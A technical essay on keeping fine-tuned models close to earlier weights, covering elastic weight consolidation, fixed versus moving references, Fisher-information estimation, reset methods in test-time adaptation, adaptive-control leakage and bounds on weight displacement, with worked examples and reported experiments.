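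An anchor penalty limits each update, but it doesn't limit the total drift if its reference moves with the weights. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model every week, and the data always push the weights in one direction with a constant gradient of size g. With a fixed reference and a penalty of strength λ, the weights settle at a distance g/λ from the reference, where the penalty balances the gradient, and stay there however many weeks pass. If the company resets the reference to the latest weights after each update, each update can move the weights another g/λ, for a total of 52g/λ after a year. The sequence of updates then acts as an integrator, like an adaptive law without leakage.

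A moving reference has the advantage of not biasing the model permanently toward θ0, as a fixed one does even when θ0 is wrong for the new task. In the quadratic case above, with h equal to λ and a fixed reference, the weights stop halfway to θ∗ however many updates follow. If the reference moves, each update halves the remaining distance, and less than 1 per cent of it is left after seven updates. This is welcome if θ∗ represents a skill that the model should learn, but the model also absorbs almost all of a flaw that every week's data share.

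A developer can use both references by penalizing distance from the safety-trained checkpoint with strength λ₁ and distance from the last deployed version with strength λ₂. Under the same constant push g, the first update moves the weights by g/(λ₁ + λ₂), and later updates move them less. The fixed reference keeps the total movement from exceeding g/λ₁, and the moving reference slows the approach to that limit.

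### Penalties that accumulate

EWC was designed for a series of tasks. In its original form, each finished task adds a penalty centred on the weights at the end of that task, so storage grows with the number of tasks. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (2017) argues that separate penalties also count early tasks more than once. Training on task B already penalises moving away from the weights of task A, so the weights after task B reflect both tasks. Another penalty around the weights of task A then gives that task too much influence. The paper proposes a single penalty centred on the latest weights.

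Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, turn this idea into online EWC. After each task, the reference moves to the latest weights, while the Fisher information F accumulates:

F_total ← γF_total + F_new

The discount γ, a number below 1, gradually reduces the influence of old tasks. The penalty for the next task uses the discounted total, so it tends to become stiffer as tasks accumulate.

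An example with a single weight shows what this does. Let every task have a quadratic loss with the same Fisher information, let a_t be the best value of the weight for task t, and leave out the discount by setting γ = 1. The weight after task t is then

θ_t = θ_(t−1) + (a_t − θ_(t−1))/t

This is the running average of all the best values so far. Every task has equal influence even though the reference moves, because the penalty stiffens with each task enough to compensate. But the tenth task shifts the weight only a tenth of the way toward its own best value, and the hundredth only a hundredth.

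With γ = 0.9, a new task always shifts the weight at least 10 per cent of the way, but old tasks lose influence. A task from 52 updates ago has only 0.4 per cent as much influence as the latest. Schwarz and colleagues consider this forgetting useful, since a network of fixed size needs room for new tasks. In a chat model, however, the discount would also weaken the protection of safety training, unless the developers gave it a separate, permanent penalty.

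In real networks, however, old Fisher information values become less accurate as the weights move, because they describe how the outputs respond to small changes around one set of weights. Schwarz and colleagues found that moving the reference weights made the network retain less of what it had learned on older tasks.

Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026), in *NORACL*, derive the loss of capacity to learn for a small network, following the original work on EWC. The network has M hidden units with fixed random input weights, and only its output weights W learn. Each task is to associate one random pattern with one answer y. Let x be the hidden units' response to the pattern, scaled to length 1. Every task adds 1/M to the Fisher information of each output weight, so by task t the penalty has strength t/M. Minimising the squared error plus this penalty gives

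W_t = W_(t−1) + (y − W_(t−1)x)xᵀ/(1 + t/M)

The term y − W_(t−1)x is the old weights' error on the new pattern. Without a penalty, the denominator would be 1 and the update would remove the whole error. With the penalty, a network of 100 hidden units corrects about half of the error on the 100th task and a tenth on the 900th. When t is much larger than M, the corrected share is roughly M/t, so a larger network takes proportionally longer to lose its capacity to learn.

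Their method, NORACL, adds new hidden units when the old ones are too constrained, and the new units start without any penalty. On 50 scrambled-digit tasks, the growing network ended with the best average accuracy, though only about 48 per cent. Two fixed networks under online EWC did worse, including one that started at the growing network's final size. The software kept a running average of the Fisher information instead of a sum, so the penalty did not have to grow as it does in the derivation. The number of weights still free to change fell anyway, as more of them became important to some task. The networks had only a few dozen units per layer, and Raghunathan and colleagues expect larger ones to last longer, so the result can't be used to predict how many updates a language model could take.

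Resisting weight changes can still be worthwhile when the environment changes slowly. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) trained simulated walking robots whose body mass drifted during training. Robots trained with online EWC outperformed robots trained with either of two methods meant to keep the network able to learn: periodically reinitializing the least-used units, or reinitializing the last layer once.

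A chain of copies of the weights worked even better. The first copy learns from the data, each copy pulls on its neighbours, and later copies change more slowly, so the chain contains moving references at several speeds. A leakage term pulls the last copy toward zero. Chains with six or more slow copies worked better than shorter ones. The updates between copies must use plain gradient descent, because Adam's rescaling would distort the different speeds, much as it distorts an anchor penalty included in the gradient. The experiments measured how well the robots coped with the drift, not whether they kept any particular earlier behaviour.

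### References and resets during deployment

Weight anchoring gets longer trials in test-time adaptation, where a deployed model keeps adjusting its weights to the inputs it receives, without correct labels. For example, an image classifier might adapt to fog by making its predictions more confident. This is closer to adaptive control than ordinary fine-tuning is, because adaptation has no fixed end and the model's errors affect its later training.

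One common design trains a "student" network to agree with a "teacher" whose weights are a moving average of the student's. At each step, the teacher keeps a fraction β of its old weights and takes the rest from the student. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) shows that the original weights contribute only βⁿ to the teacher after n steps. With the usual β of 0.999, this share falls to half after about 700 steps and to less than 0.01 per cent after 10,000. The teacher then picks up the student's errors, and the student is trained to reproduce them.

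Their remedy is to leave the teacher at the original weights. They tested a simple version on a standard sequence of distorted photographs, where the unadapted model's accuracy was 18.0 per cent. Accuracy was 27.3 per cent with the moving teacher and 28.8 per cent with the fixed one. When they repeated the sequence 20 times, the student's accuracy fell to 7.9 per cent with the moving teacher but reached 31.3 per cent with the fixed one. Across four published methods and 40 long tests, the student fell at least one point below the unadapted model in 21 tests with a moving teacher and in three with a fixed one.

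The fixed teacher sometimes prevented useful adaptation. With one of the four methods, it reduced accuracy on the repeated photographs from 52.8 to 35.4 per cent. A very slowly moving teacher, with β = 0.9999, beat the fixed one over 20 repetitions but did much worse over 100. In all these experiments the teacher influences the student through its outputs, not through a penalty on the weights, so the results support a fixed reference but do not test weight anchoring itself.

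In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested a weight anchor by comparing EATA, an adaptation method that penalizes distance from the initial weights, with the same method without the penalty. They also tested a cruder method, RDumb, which drops the penalty and resets the model to its pretrained weights every 1,000 steps. On a moderately difficult stream of 7.5 million distorted images, the unadapted model averaged 17.3 per cent accuracy. EATA averaged only 1.1 per cent without the penalty and 35.4 per cent with it, while RDumb averaged 38.9 per cent. On a stream a tenth as long, the penalty lowered EATA's accuracy from 43.8 to 41.8 per cent, and RDumb again did best, with 46.5 per cent.

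The anchor's success depended on the network. With a vision transformer, another type of image classifier, the unadapted model scored 42.0 per cent on the long stream, the anchored one 38.5 per cent and RDumb 50.2 per cent. The anchored model did worse than the unadapted one even though the penalty discouraged movement away from the unadapted weights. A stronger penalty did not fix this. Press and colleagues also tracked the size of the weights in a run without resets. The weights grew very large only after accuracy had collapsed, so an alarm based on weight size would have come too late.

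Resets limit displacement without any assumption about the shape of the loss. If no step is longer than r and the model resets every 1,000 steps, the weights stay within 1,000r of their pretrained values. RDumb loses little by starting over because adaptation is fast in this setting, reaching its best accuracy after about 200 steps. Resetting every 125 steps lowered accuracy on a tuning set to 42.1 per cent, from 46.7 per cent with resets every 1,000 steps. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model when its predictions show signs of harmful drift, instead of on a fixed schedule, and gains two to three percentage points over RDumb.

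A company with weekly updates could do something similar by starting each week's fine-tuning from the safety-trained checkpoint and training on all the examples collected so far. Errors in one version's weights would not carry over to the next, though flaws in the examples would remain. Each run would need more compute as the collection grew, and longer runs could move the weights farther from the checkpoint.

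## Choosing how strongly to hold each weight

A plain anchor penalty pulls every weight towards its old value with the same strength λ. Some weights matter far more to the old behaviour than others, so a penalty strong enough to protect the important ones also holds back weights that could change harmlessly. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) instead sets the strength for each weight according to its Fisher information. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced the method in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). They likened the penalty to springs that tie the weights to their old values, with stiffer springs for the weights that matter most.

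### Deriving the penalty from Bayes' rule

EWC treats the weights as unknown quantities that data make more or less probable. Suppose a network learned an old task from data A and now has to learn a new task from data B. If the two sets of data are independent, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant

The best weights maximize the left-hand side. The term −log p(B | θ) is the ordinary training loss, summed over the new examples. The other term, p(θ | A), is the posterior of the old task, the probability of each setting of the weights given the old data. It contains all the information from the old data about the weights, so anyone who knew it could train on B without keeping A.

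Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network. EWC approximates it by a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution, with its peak at the old weights θ0. For a single weight, the logarithm of a Gaussian is

−½P(θ − θ0)² + constant

where P is the precision, the inverse of the variance. A high precision means that the old data fixed the weight within a narrow range. With many weights the precision is a matrix, but EWC keeps only its diagonal, which has one entry per weight, and so ignores interactions between weights.

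The precision comes from the Fisher information. The diagonal entry for weight i is

F_i = average of (∂ log p(y | x)/∂θ_i)²

where the average runs over inputs x from the old task and over outputs y drawn from the model's own predictions at θ0. The entry is large if a small change in the weight would noticeably alter the probabilities of the model's outputs. Near a minimum of the old loss, F_i also approximates the curvature of that loss per example, so with N_A old examples the precision is about N_A × F_i. Substituting this into Bayes' rule and dividing by the number of new examples, N_B, gives the quantity that EWC minimises:

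L(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i(θ_i − θ0_i)²

Here L is the average loss on the new data. The derivation gives λ = N_A/N_B, so λ would be a million for a model pretrained on a trillion words and fine-tuned on a million. In practice developers choose λ by experiment, because the Gaussian is only an approximation and their estimates of F_i differ in scale.

The EWC penalty pulls weight i back toward θ0_i at a rate proportional to λF_i(θ_i − θ0_i), so EWC is leakage with a separate σ for each weight.

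### An example with two weights

Suppose the old loss has curvature 10 in the first weight and 0.1 in the second, so the old behaviour depends much more on the first. The new loss has curvature 1 in both weights. It equals 1 at θ0, where training starts, and its minimum is displaced from θ0 by (1, 1). With EWC at λ = 1, each weight stops at a displacement of 1/(1 + F_i) from θ0, by the same weighted average as for L2-SP. The table compares EWC with training without a penalty and with a uniform penalty of strength 1.83, chosen to give the same new-task loss as EWC.

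| Penalty | Movement of the two weights | Displacement | New-task loss | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0 | 5.05 |
| Uniform | (0.35, 0.35) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| EWC | (0.09, 0.91) | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

The model trained with EWC learns as much of the new task as the one trained with the uniform penalty, with about an eighth of the damage. Its weights also move almost twice as far, so judging the models by displacement alone would lead to choosing the worse one.

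The advantage depends on accurate Fisher values. If a poor estimate put both entries at 0.1, EWC with λ = 1 would let each weight move by 0.91, and the old loss would rise by 4.17. Raising λ would reduce this increase, but with equal entries EWC is a uniform penalty and can do no better than the middle row.

de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, give a useful approximation for a strong penalty. Each weight then moves by an amount proportional to the new task's gradient divided by that weight's Fisher entry. In the example the gradients are equal at the start, so the second weight moves about a hundred times as far as the first.

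### Estimating the Fisher entries

The estimate requires one pass over a sample of data, before fine-tuning begins:

1. Choose inputs that represent the behaviour to be kept, and run the model on them with its weights at θ0.
2. For each input, draw an output at random from the model's own predicted probabilities. A language model does this for the next token (a word or part of a word) at each position.
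3. Compute the gradient of that output's log-probability, one example at a time, and square every entry.
4. Average the squares over the examples, and store them with a copy of θ0.

Many programs skip the random draw in step 2 and use the correct answer from the data set. The result is the empirical Fisher, and it can differ greatly from the true one. Take a model with a single weight w that answers yes with probability p, where w is the log-odds of yes. The derivative of the log-probability is 1 − p for yes and −p for no. If p is 0.99 and yes is correct, the empirical Fisher is 0.01², or 0.0001. The true Fisher counts both answers in proportion to their probability:

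0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099

This is 99 times as large. Both values shrink as the model becomes more certain, but the empirical one shrinks much faster.

Random draws give the true value on average, but the estimate is very noisy because nearly all of that value comes from the rare answer "no". In 100 draws there is a 37 per cent chance that "no" never comes up, and the estimate is then also 0.0001. With only two possible answers, it is better to compute the gradient for both and weight each by its probability, as in the sum above.

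Kirkpatrick and colleagues said that the entries were easy to calculate, but not how to calculate them. They used the true Fisher, according to *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), but other programmers have used different methods. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, Van de Ven (2025) compared five ways of calculating the entries on small photographs, which a network learned to classify in five successive tasks of two categories each. The accuracies are averages over 30 runs.

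| Estimate | Old examples used | Answers used for the gradient | Final accuracy (per cent) | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | All | Every category, weighted by probability | 84.9 | 972 |
| Exact, small sample | 500 | Every category, weighted by probability | 84.6 | 668 |
| Sampled | All | One drawn from the model | 83.8 | 817 |
| Empirical | All | The correct one | 83.3 | 817 |
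| Batched empirical | All, in batches | The correct one | 83.4 | 667 |
| No EWC | None | None | 69.5 | 627 |

The batched version adds up the gradients of many examples before squaring them, so gradients with opposite signs cancel. Van de Ven thinks it is probably the most common version, because popular software libraries use it. Every version of EWC improved accuracy by about 14 points, and the best and worst estimates were 1.6 points apart, with a standard error of about 0.7 on each figure. The choice of estimate had a much larger effect on λ. In a similar test on handwritten digits, the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one, so a λ copied from another project may be far too small or too large.

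Van de Ven recommends calculating the true Fisher exactly on fewer examples when computing time is short. This is hard to do for a language model, which may have more than 100,000 possible tokens at each position and would need a separate gradient for each. The practical alternative is to estimate it by sampling tokens from the model.

### When the model is too sure of itself

Developers estimate Fisher values at the end of training, when the model fits most of its examples well and its confidence makes the values low. Liu and Chang (2026) argue in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* that EWC therefore leaves some of the most important weights almost unprotected. They propose reversing the sign of the model's scores for all the possible answers when computing the Fisher values, so that a confident correct answer looks like a confident mistake and produces a large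 gradient.

They tested this on a model that learned four tasks combining images and text. One task was to judge whether a statement about a pair of photographs was true. Under ordinary EWC, accuracy on that task fell from 72.9 per cent to 52.1 per cent, close to guessing, by the end of the last task. With reversed scores it fell only from 72.8 to 66.5 per cent, and the model learned the later tasks equally well.

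*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) attributes the problem to the empirical Fisher, which to first order penalises changes in the loss on each old example. The loss on a well-learned example is nearly flat, so it adds little to the penalty, even though a larger change in the weights could still make the model's answer wrong. Wiest divides each example's contribution by the squared size of the loss gradient with respect to the model's outputs (plus a small constant), so that confident and uncertain examples count about equally.

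This raised accuracy on an image test by 2.0 percentage points over ordinary EWC (95 per cent confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1), but the two methods performed about equally on a series of language tasks. Wiest also tried Liu and Chang's reversal, which did about as well as ordinary EWC on language. On images, it was slightly worse at classification (56.9 per cent accuracy against 59.8) but much better at segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel (a score of 0.31 against 0.09). The reversal's benefit seems to depend heavily on the task.

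### Which data represent the old behaviour

The Fisher information describes sensitivity on particular inputs. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly defines it relative to a reference distribution that represents the abilities to be retained. If an insurer estimates it from ordinary customer questions, the sample will contain no dangerous requests, so weights that matter only for refusals will get low entries and EWC will barely constrain them.

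Few people who fine-tune a language model have its original training data, so they use substitutes. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* pretrained its own models, so it could use 100 batches of text from the same source as the pretraining data. Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, used MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and acknowledge that this choice still needs a theoretical justification. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) left EWC out of its comparison because the original data were unavailable. Pulling all weights toward their original values with equal strength needs no data. When a Qwen model learned Korean, this method removed 64 per cent of the forgetting but also 15 per cent of the new learning.

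Developers who trained the model themselves may already have a usable estimate in Adam's running average of squared gradients. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) uses this average in place of the Fisher entries. The average performed slightly better than the Fisher in three continual-learning set-ups, and both clearly beat equal weighting. It covers mostly recent batches, so it reflects the last stage of training more than the earlier ones.

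EWC also triples the memory needed to hold the model, because it stores a reference weight and a Fisher entry for each weight in training. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this memory by combining EWC with low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product is added to them. The method applies the penalty to the product AB, since separate penalties on A and B wouldn't account for how each weight's change depends on both.

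In Zheng and colleagues' test on ten successive image tasks, final accuracy was 83.0 per cent without EWC, 86.4 per cent with separate penalties and 87.9 per cent with a penalty on the product. Accuracy was only 83.9 per cent when the Fisher entries were computed once, on the pretrained model. They attribute this lower accuracy to noise from directions that belong to the frozen weights.

### From digits and video games to language models

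Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels differently for each task. Ordinary training made the network forget earlier tasks. A uniform penalty preserved the first task much better but left too little freedom to learn the second, while EWC allowed the network to do both. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting on scrambled and rotated digits but slightly slows new learning.

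The original study also trained one network on ten Atari games in turn. Each game counted for at most one point, awarded for human-level play. The network's total score stayed below one without EWC, but EWC let it learn several games. It still did not match ten separate networks.

To find out why, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a network trained on a single game. Noise did less harm when they made it smaller for weights with high Fisher entries, which supports the idea that those weights matter more. They then restricted the noise to weights that were completely irrelevant according to the Fisher information. This should have been harmless, but it did as much harm as the noise shaped by the Fisher entries. They concluded that EWC is overconfident about which weights are unimportant.

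Results on language models are more mixed. Šliogeris and colleagues trained all the weights of the two-billion-parameter model Gemma2 on Lithuanian web text. Without EWC, its scores fell sharply on English tests of knowledge and reasoning. With EWC, it did better on all seven English tests and on five of the seven Lithuanian versions. It also kept its ability to solve school mathematics problems when λ exceeded a million, although the web text contained little mathematics. When λ exceeded about 10¹¹, the model hardly changed during training. Anchoring helped, but Šliogeris and colleagues did not try a uniform penalty, so the experiment does not show whether the Fisher entries contributed.

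*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. Its experiment trained a model on new facts and measured how well the model remembered facts it already knew. The Fisher entries were estimated from a sample of known facts. With EWC at the best λ, the model learned 95 per cent of the new facts and retained 83 per cent of the held-out old ones. A uniform pull toward the earlier weights gave 95 and 81 per cent, though its strength was not fully tuned. Stronger EWC raised retention to 87 per cent but cut the share of new facts learned to 44 per cent. EWC followed the same trade-off as the uniform penalty, so the Fisher information added very little here.

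In Wiest's language experiment, a Qwen model with three billion parameters learned three tasks in turn. EWC raised the final score from 57.6 to 59.7 and reduced average forgetting from 11.4 to 7.6 points, so about two-thirds of the forgetting remained. Pretraining also affects the trade-off between learning and forgetting. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned small language models on computer code and on music with EWC. The trade-off was better for models pretrained with a method that seeks flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little harm, than for those pretrained with AdamW.

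### Directional leakage

Control engineers have also tried to avoid pulling equally on every parameter, but they choose the directions differently. Hovd and Bitmead split the parameter space according to the current data. In the notation used for leakage above, each step of their method is

θ ← θ + P(correction from the data) + rP⊥(θ0 − θ)

P keeps the part of a change that lies in directions about which recent data are informative, and P⊥ keeps the rest. The number r, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the leakage. The method finds the informative directions by adding up the products of the measured signals over a window of past data and keeping the directions with the largest totals. The number of directions to keep comes from theory, since each sine wave in the input allows two parameters to be identified.

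They first applied directional leakage to the system with two unknown parameters and a constant input, where the estimates had drifted along a line of equally good values. The estimates now settled at one point on the line and showed no significant drift. Ordinary leakage would have pulled them off the line and made the steady-state gain wrong.

Hovd and Bitmead's second simulation was a complete adaptive controller with five unknown parameters. It had to follow the sum of two sine waves, which is enough to identify only four of the parameters. Over about two million samples, the estimates drifted without leakage and stayed steady with it, apart from some noise. The system followed its target about equally well in both runs, so the simulation shows that the method stops drift, but not that it improves control. They also warn that bursting can still occur before the estimates settle, and suggest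 adding projection where this is a serious concern.

EWC pulls on weights that the old data determined, whereas directional leakage pulls on parameters that the new data do not determine. The table shows the consequences for a single weight.

| Old data determine the weight | New data determine the weight | EWC | Directional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Pulls, at some cost to new learning | No pull, so the new data decide |
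| Yes | No | Pulls | Pulls |
| No | Yes | Almost no pull | No pull |
| No | No | Almost no pull, so noise can move the weight | Pulls |

The two-weight example belongs in the first and third rows. The new data determine both weights, so directional leakage would not pull on either. Both would move the full distance of 1, and the old loss would rise by 5.05, as it does without a penalty. This is the right result for an estimator, because new measurements of the same system should override an old guess. But in fine-tuning, the old behaviour is still worth keeping, and the new data may conflict with it.

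The last row shows a weakness of EWC. The leakage bound needs a positive σ in every direction, but EWC gives none to a weight whose Fisher entry is zero. If the new data do not constrain that weight either, it can drift without limit. This drift could be harmful, because Kirkpatrick and colleagues' noise test suggests that such weights can matter. Adding a small uniform penalty to EWC would restore the bound but would slightly hinder new learning.

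Directional leakage would be difficult to apply to a whole language model, because nobody can search billions of weights for informative directions as Hovd and Bitmead do with five. Checking each weight's gradient separately takes less computation but can mislead. *A Deafening Silence* locates forgetting in the output embeddings of tokens that never occur in the new data. A token's output embedding is the set of weights used to score it as a possible next token. Training lowers the scores of absent tokens at every step, so these weights have nonzero gradients, even though they may look undetermined. A test that looked only for zero gradients would leave them unanchored.

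### Prior distributions in adaptive laws

The closest control counterpart of EWC's Gaussian is a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters that engineers specify before the controller starts. Boveiri, Khosravi and Mohajerin Esfahani build one into the adaptive law in *Leveraging Statistical Prior Knowledge in Adaptive Control of Nonlinear Systems*. They start the estimate at the prior's most probable value and set the gain to the inverse of the curvature of the prior's negative logarithm. For a Gaussian prior, this gain is the covariance, the inverse of the precision. The estimate then changes slowly in directions where the prior is narrow and quickly where it is wide. A constant gain in an ordinary adaptive law therefore already implies a Gaussian prior.

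Unlike EWC, this law has no term that pulls the estimate back, so the prior affects only the starting point and the speed of learning in each direction. When many parameter values fit the data, the prior can still determine where the estimate ends up. Boveiri and colleagues prove that if the estimate converges to a value that reproduces the system's behaviour along its whole path, that value is the most probable of all those that do so.

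A variation on the two-weight example shows how similar this is to EWC. The prior has precisions of 10 and 0.1, and the new data determine only that the two displacements should sum to 1. The adaptive law's gains are the inverses of the precisions, 0.1 and 10, so the second weight moves a hundred times as fast as the first, and the estimate converges to about (0.01, 0.99). EWC with λ = 1 and a new-task curvature of 1 along the sum moves the weights in the same proportion, but the displacements total only 0.91. As λ falls toward zero, the EWC solution approaches that of the adaptive law.

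The difference matters when the data determine both weights, as in the original example. The adaptive law then moves the weights all the way to (1, 1), however confident the prior was about the first weight, while EWC holds that weight near its old value. Noise can also move the adaptive law's estimate in a direction the data do not determine, and unlike EWC, the law has no pull to bring it back. Boveiri and colleagues list sigma-modification among the optional additions that would make their law more robust.

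In simulations of 1,000 systems resembling a one-joint robot arm, each with different parameters, the law made the systems stray less from their targets and settle faster, on average, than a constant gain did. The test favoured the method somewhat, because the priors were fitted to the parameters of the same 1,000 systems. Someone fine-tuning a language model has only one set of old weights, so they have to infer from the model's sensitivity how far each weight could safely have differed.

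## Setting the penalty strength and bounding weight movement

EWC sets how firmly to hold each weight relative to the others. The developer still has to choose the overall strength λ, and needs to know how far the weights can move under it. The loss, the size of the optimizer's steps and projection onto a ball each bound that distance under different assumptions.

To compare the bounds, suppose a small model has 12.6 million weights with a typical size of 0.02. Their norm is √12,600,000 × 0.02, or about 71, so a displacement of 0.071 is a relative displacement of 0.1 per cent.

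### A bound from the loss

Suppose training starts at the reference weights, and the penalized loss is no higher at the end than at the start. The penalty is zero at the start, so

L(θ) + (λ/2)|θ − θ0|² ≤ L(θ0)

Rearranging gives

|θ − θ0| ≤ √(2(L(θ0) − L(θ))/λ)

This argument does not depend on the shape of the loss, so it holds for a deep network. It also holds if the developer stops training early. L must be the average loss over all the fine-tuning data, since the loss on a single batch can fall by chance. With a decoupled pull, Adam does not minimize this penalized loss, so the condition may fail.

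If the loss falls by 1, λ = 0.01 allows a displacement of up to √200, or about 14, which is 20 per cent of the norm. Guaranteeing that the displacement stays within 0.1 per cent requires a λ of about 400, but the loss could then hardly fall. If the norm of the loss gradient never exceeds 1, plain gradient descent with λ = 400 keeps the weights within 1/400 of θ0, and over that distance the loss can fall by at most 0.0025.

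The λ needed also depends on the number of weights. A model with a thousand times as many weights of the same typical magnitude has a norm about 32 times as large, so a λ of only 0.4 gives the same relative guarantee. A λ that works for a small model may therefore be far too strong for a large one.

The bound limits the total displacement, but not how it is distributed among the weights. With λ = 0.01, a single weight could move by 14, or 700 times its typical size, if all the others stayed still. Under EWC, the same argument limits only the sum of F_i(θ_i − θ0_i)², not the displacement.

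The bound is mainly useful for planning, because checking its condition after training requires computing the penalty, which already gives the displacement.

### A bound from the step size

A decoupled pull gives a separate bound for each weight. Let u be the optimizer's step for one weight before multiplication by the learning rate α, and let δ be that weight's distance from its reference value. Each update is

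δ ← (1 − αλ)δ − αu

Suppose u never exceeds c in size and αλ is at most 1. If δ is no larger than c/λ before an update, its size afterwards is at most

(1 − αλ)c/λ + αc = c/λ

The weight starts at δ = 0, so it always stays within c/λ of its reference. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove this for decay toward zero under any schedule of learning rates, and the same proof works for decay toward θ0. Like the bound Calme and colleagues derived for their rocket controller, c/λ is a constant divided by the leakage strength. The c/λ bound holds for any loss and any data, including data chosen to do harm.

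The assumption about c is the difficult one. Plain gradient descent has no fixed limit on its steps unless the developer clips large gradients. Adam's steps are usually no larger than about 1, but they can be larger when a big gradient follows a run of small ones. At the usual settings, Adam's running averages keep 0.9 and 0.999 of their old values at each step, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the step size to about 7.3 for any sequence of gradients.

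Xie and Li prove a tighter limit on Adam's average step, which keeps the weights from exceeding 1/λ by much as long as αλ is much smaller than 0.001 at these settings. When they trained a small language model with αλ above 0.003, its largest weight exceeded 1/λ, but it stayed within 1/λ when they lowered β₂ from 0.999 to 0.95. Fine-tuning typically keeps αλ far below 0.001. For example, α = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1 give an αλ of 0.00001.

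But the guarantee is too loose to be useful at these values. With c = 1, it allows every weight to move by 10, which is 500 times its typical size. For short runs, counting steps gives a better limit, because 10,000 steps of at most 0.0001 cannot move a weight by more than 1. Raising λ tightens the guarantee, but the proof requires αλ to be at most 1. Limiting each weight's movement to 0.1 per cent of its typical size would take a λ of 50,000, which would make αλ equal to 5.

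### A bound by projection

Projection enforces a limit directly. The program makes an ordinary update to some weights θ̂, and if they lie further than a radius R from θ0, it moves them straight back to the surface of the ball:

θ = θ0 + (θ̂ − θ0) × min(1, R/|θ̂ − θ0|)

As long as the program applies the projection after every update, including the last, setting R = 0.071 keeps the relative displacement of the example model from exceeding 0.1 per cent, whatever the loss, data or optimizer.

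| Method | Limit on displacement | Conditions | Limit in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the loss | √(2 × loss drop/λ) for all weights together | Training starts at θ0 and does not raise the penalized loss | 14 with λ = 0.01 and a loss drop of 1 |
| Decoupled pull | c/λ for each weight | Training starts at θ0, no step exceeds c, and αλ is at most 1 | 10 per weight with λ = 0.1 and c = 1 |
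| Projection | R for all weights together | The program projects after every update | 0.071, or any other chosen radius |

### Random noise and a steady gradient

A pull can be useful even when its guarantee is not, because the c/λ bound assumes that every step pushes a weight the same way. Random steps mostly cancel. Suppose that u is +1 or −1 with equal probability at each step, independently of earlier steps. The variance s² of the displacement then settles where an update leaves it unchanged:

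s² = (1 − αλ)²s² + α²

When αλ is small, this gives a spread of

s ≈ √(α/(2λ))

With α = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, the spread is 0.022, about 450 times smaller than the guaranteed limit of 10. Without the pull, the weight would follow a random walk, and its spread would reach 0.32 after ten million steps.

A steady gradient keeps pushing the weight in the same direction. If u has a constant average ū, the weight settles at a distance ū/λ from the reference, as in the weekly-update example with a fixed reference. Under Adam, ū is close to 1 for a perfectly steady gradient, however small that gradient is. If the average gradient is a tenth of the gradient's typical size, ū is about 0.1. The table compares the ū ≈ 0.1 case with pure noise, using the same α and λ.

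| Steps | Noise, no pull | Noise, with pull | Steady push, no pull | Steady push, with pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.0095 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| 100,000 | 0.032 | 0.021 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| 10 million | 0.32 | 0.022 | 100 | 1.0 |

After 10,000 steps the pull has had little effect in either case, because 1/(αλ) is again 100,000 steps. In the long run the pull removes most of the random drift, but the steady push still carries the weight to 50 times its typical size.

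Doubling λ halves the displacement from a steady push, but reduces the spread from noise by only 29 per cent. A lower learning rate also reduces the spread from noise, and it slows the weight's movement under a steady push without changing where the weight comes to rest.

In real training, a gradient rarely stays constant, since it usually shrinks as the model learns. Xie and Li also point out that weights are unlikely to reach 1/λ when the gradients are very noisy, because the noise increases Adam's divisor and shrinks the steady part of each step. Still, a lasting bias in the data, such as customers' preference for compliant answers, matters most for behaviour, and the anchor limits its effect much less than that of noise.

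### Penalty or projection

*Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* (Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil, 2020) argues that a penalty is a poor substitute for a fixed radius. For a linear model with a convex loss, every penalty strength corresponds to some radius, so the two methods are equivalent. But this equivalence requires training until the penalized loss stops changing, and developers usually stop when accuracy on held-out data levels off. When Gouk and colleagues fine-tuned two networks on photographs of pets, the accuracy levelled off before the training loss did.

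They gave each layer its own ball and compared projection with L2-SP on seven image-classification tasks. With a ResNet, accuracy averaged 71.4 per cent without an anchor, 77.1 per cent with L2-SP and 79.8 per cent with projection. Projection did better than L2-SP on six tasks. The largest gain was in classifying types of aircraft, where accuracy rose from 60.2 to 69.6 per cent.

Another measure of distance adds up the absolute changes in each unit's incoming weights and takes the largest of these sums in the layer. Projection with this measure raised the average to 80.9 per cent. A penalty based on the same measure averaged 73.7 per cent, so the advantage came from combining the measure with a hard limit. In the pet experiment, projection left many layers on the surface of their ball, while the penalty did not hold them to any comparable limit.

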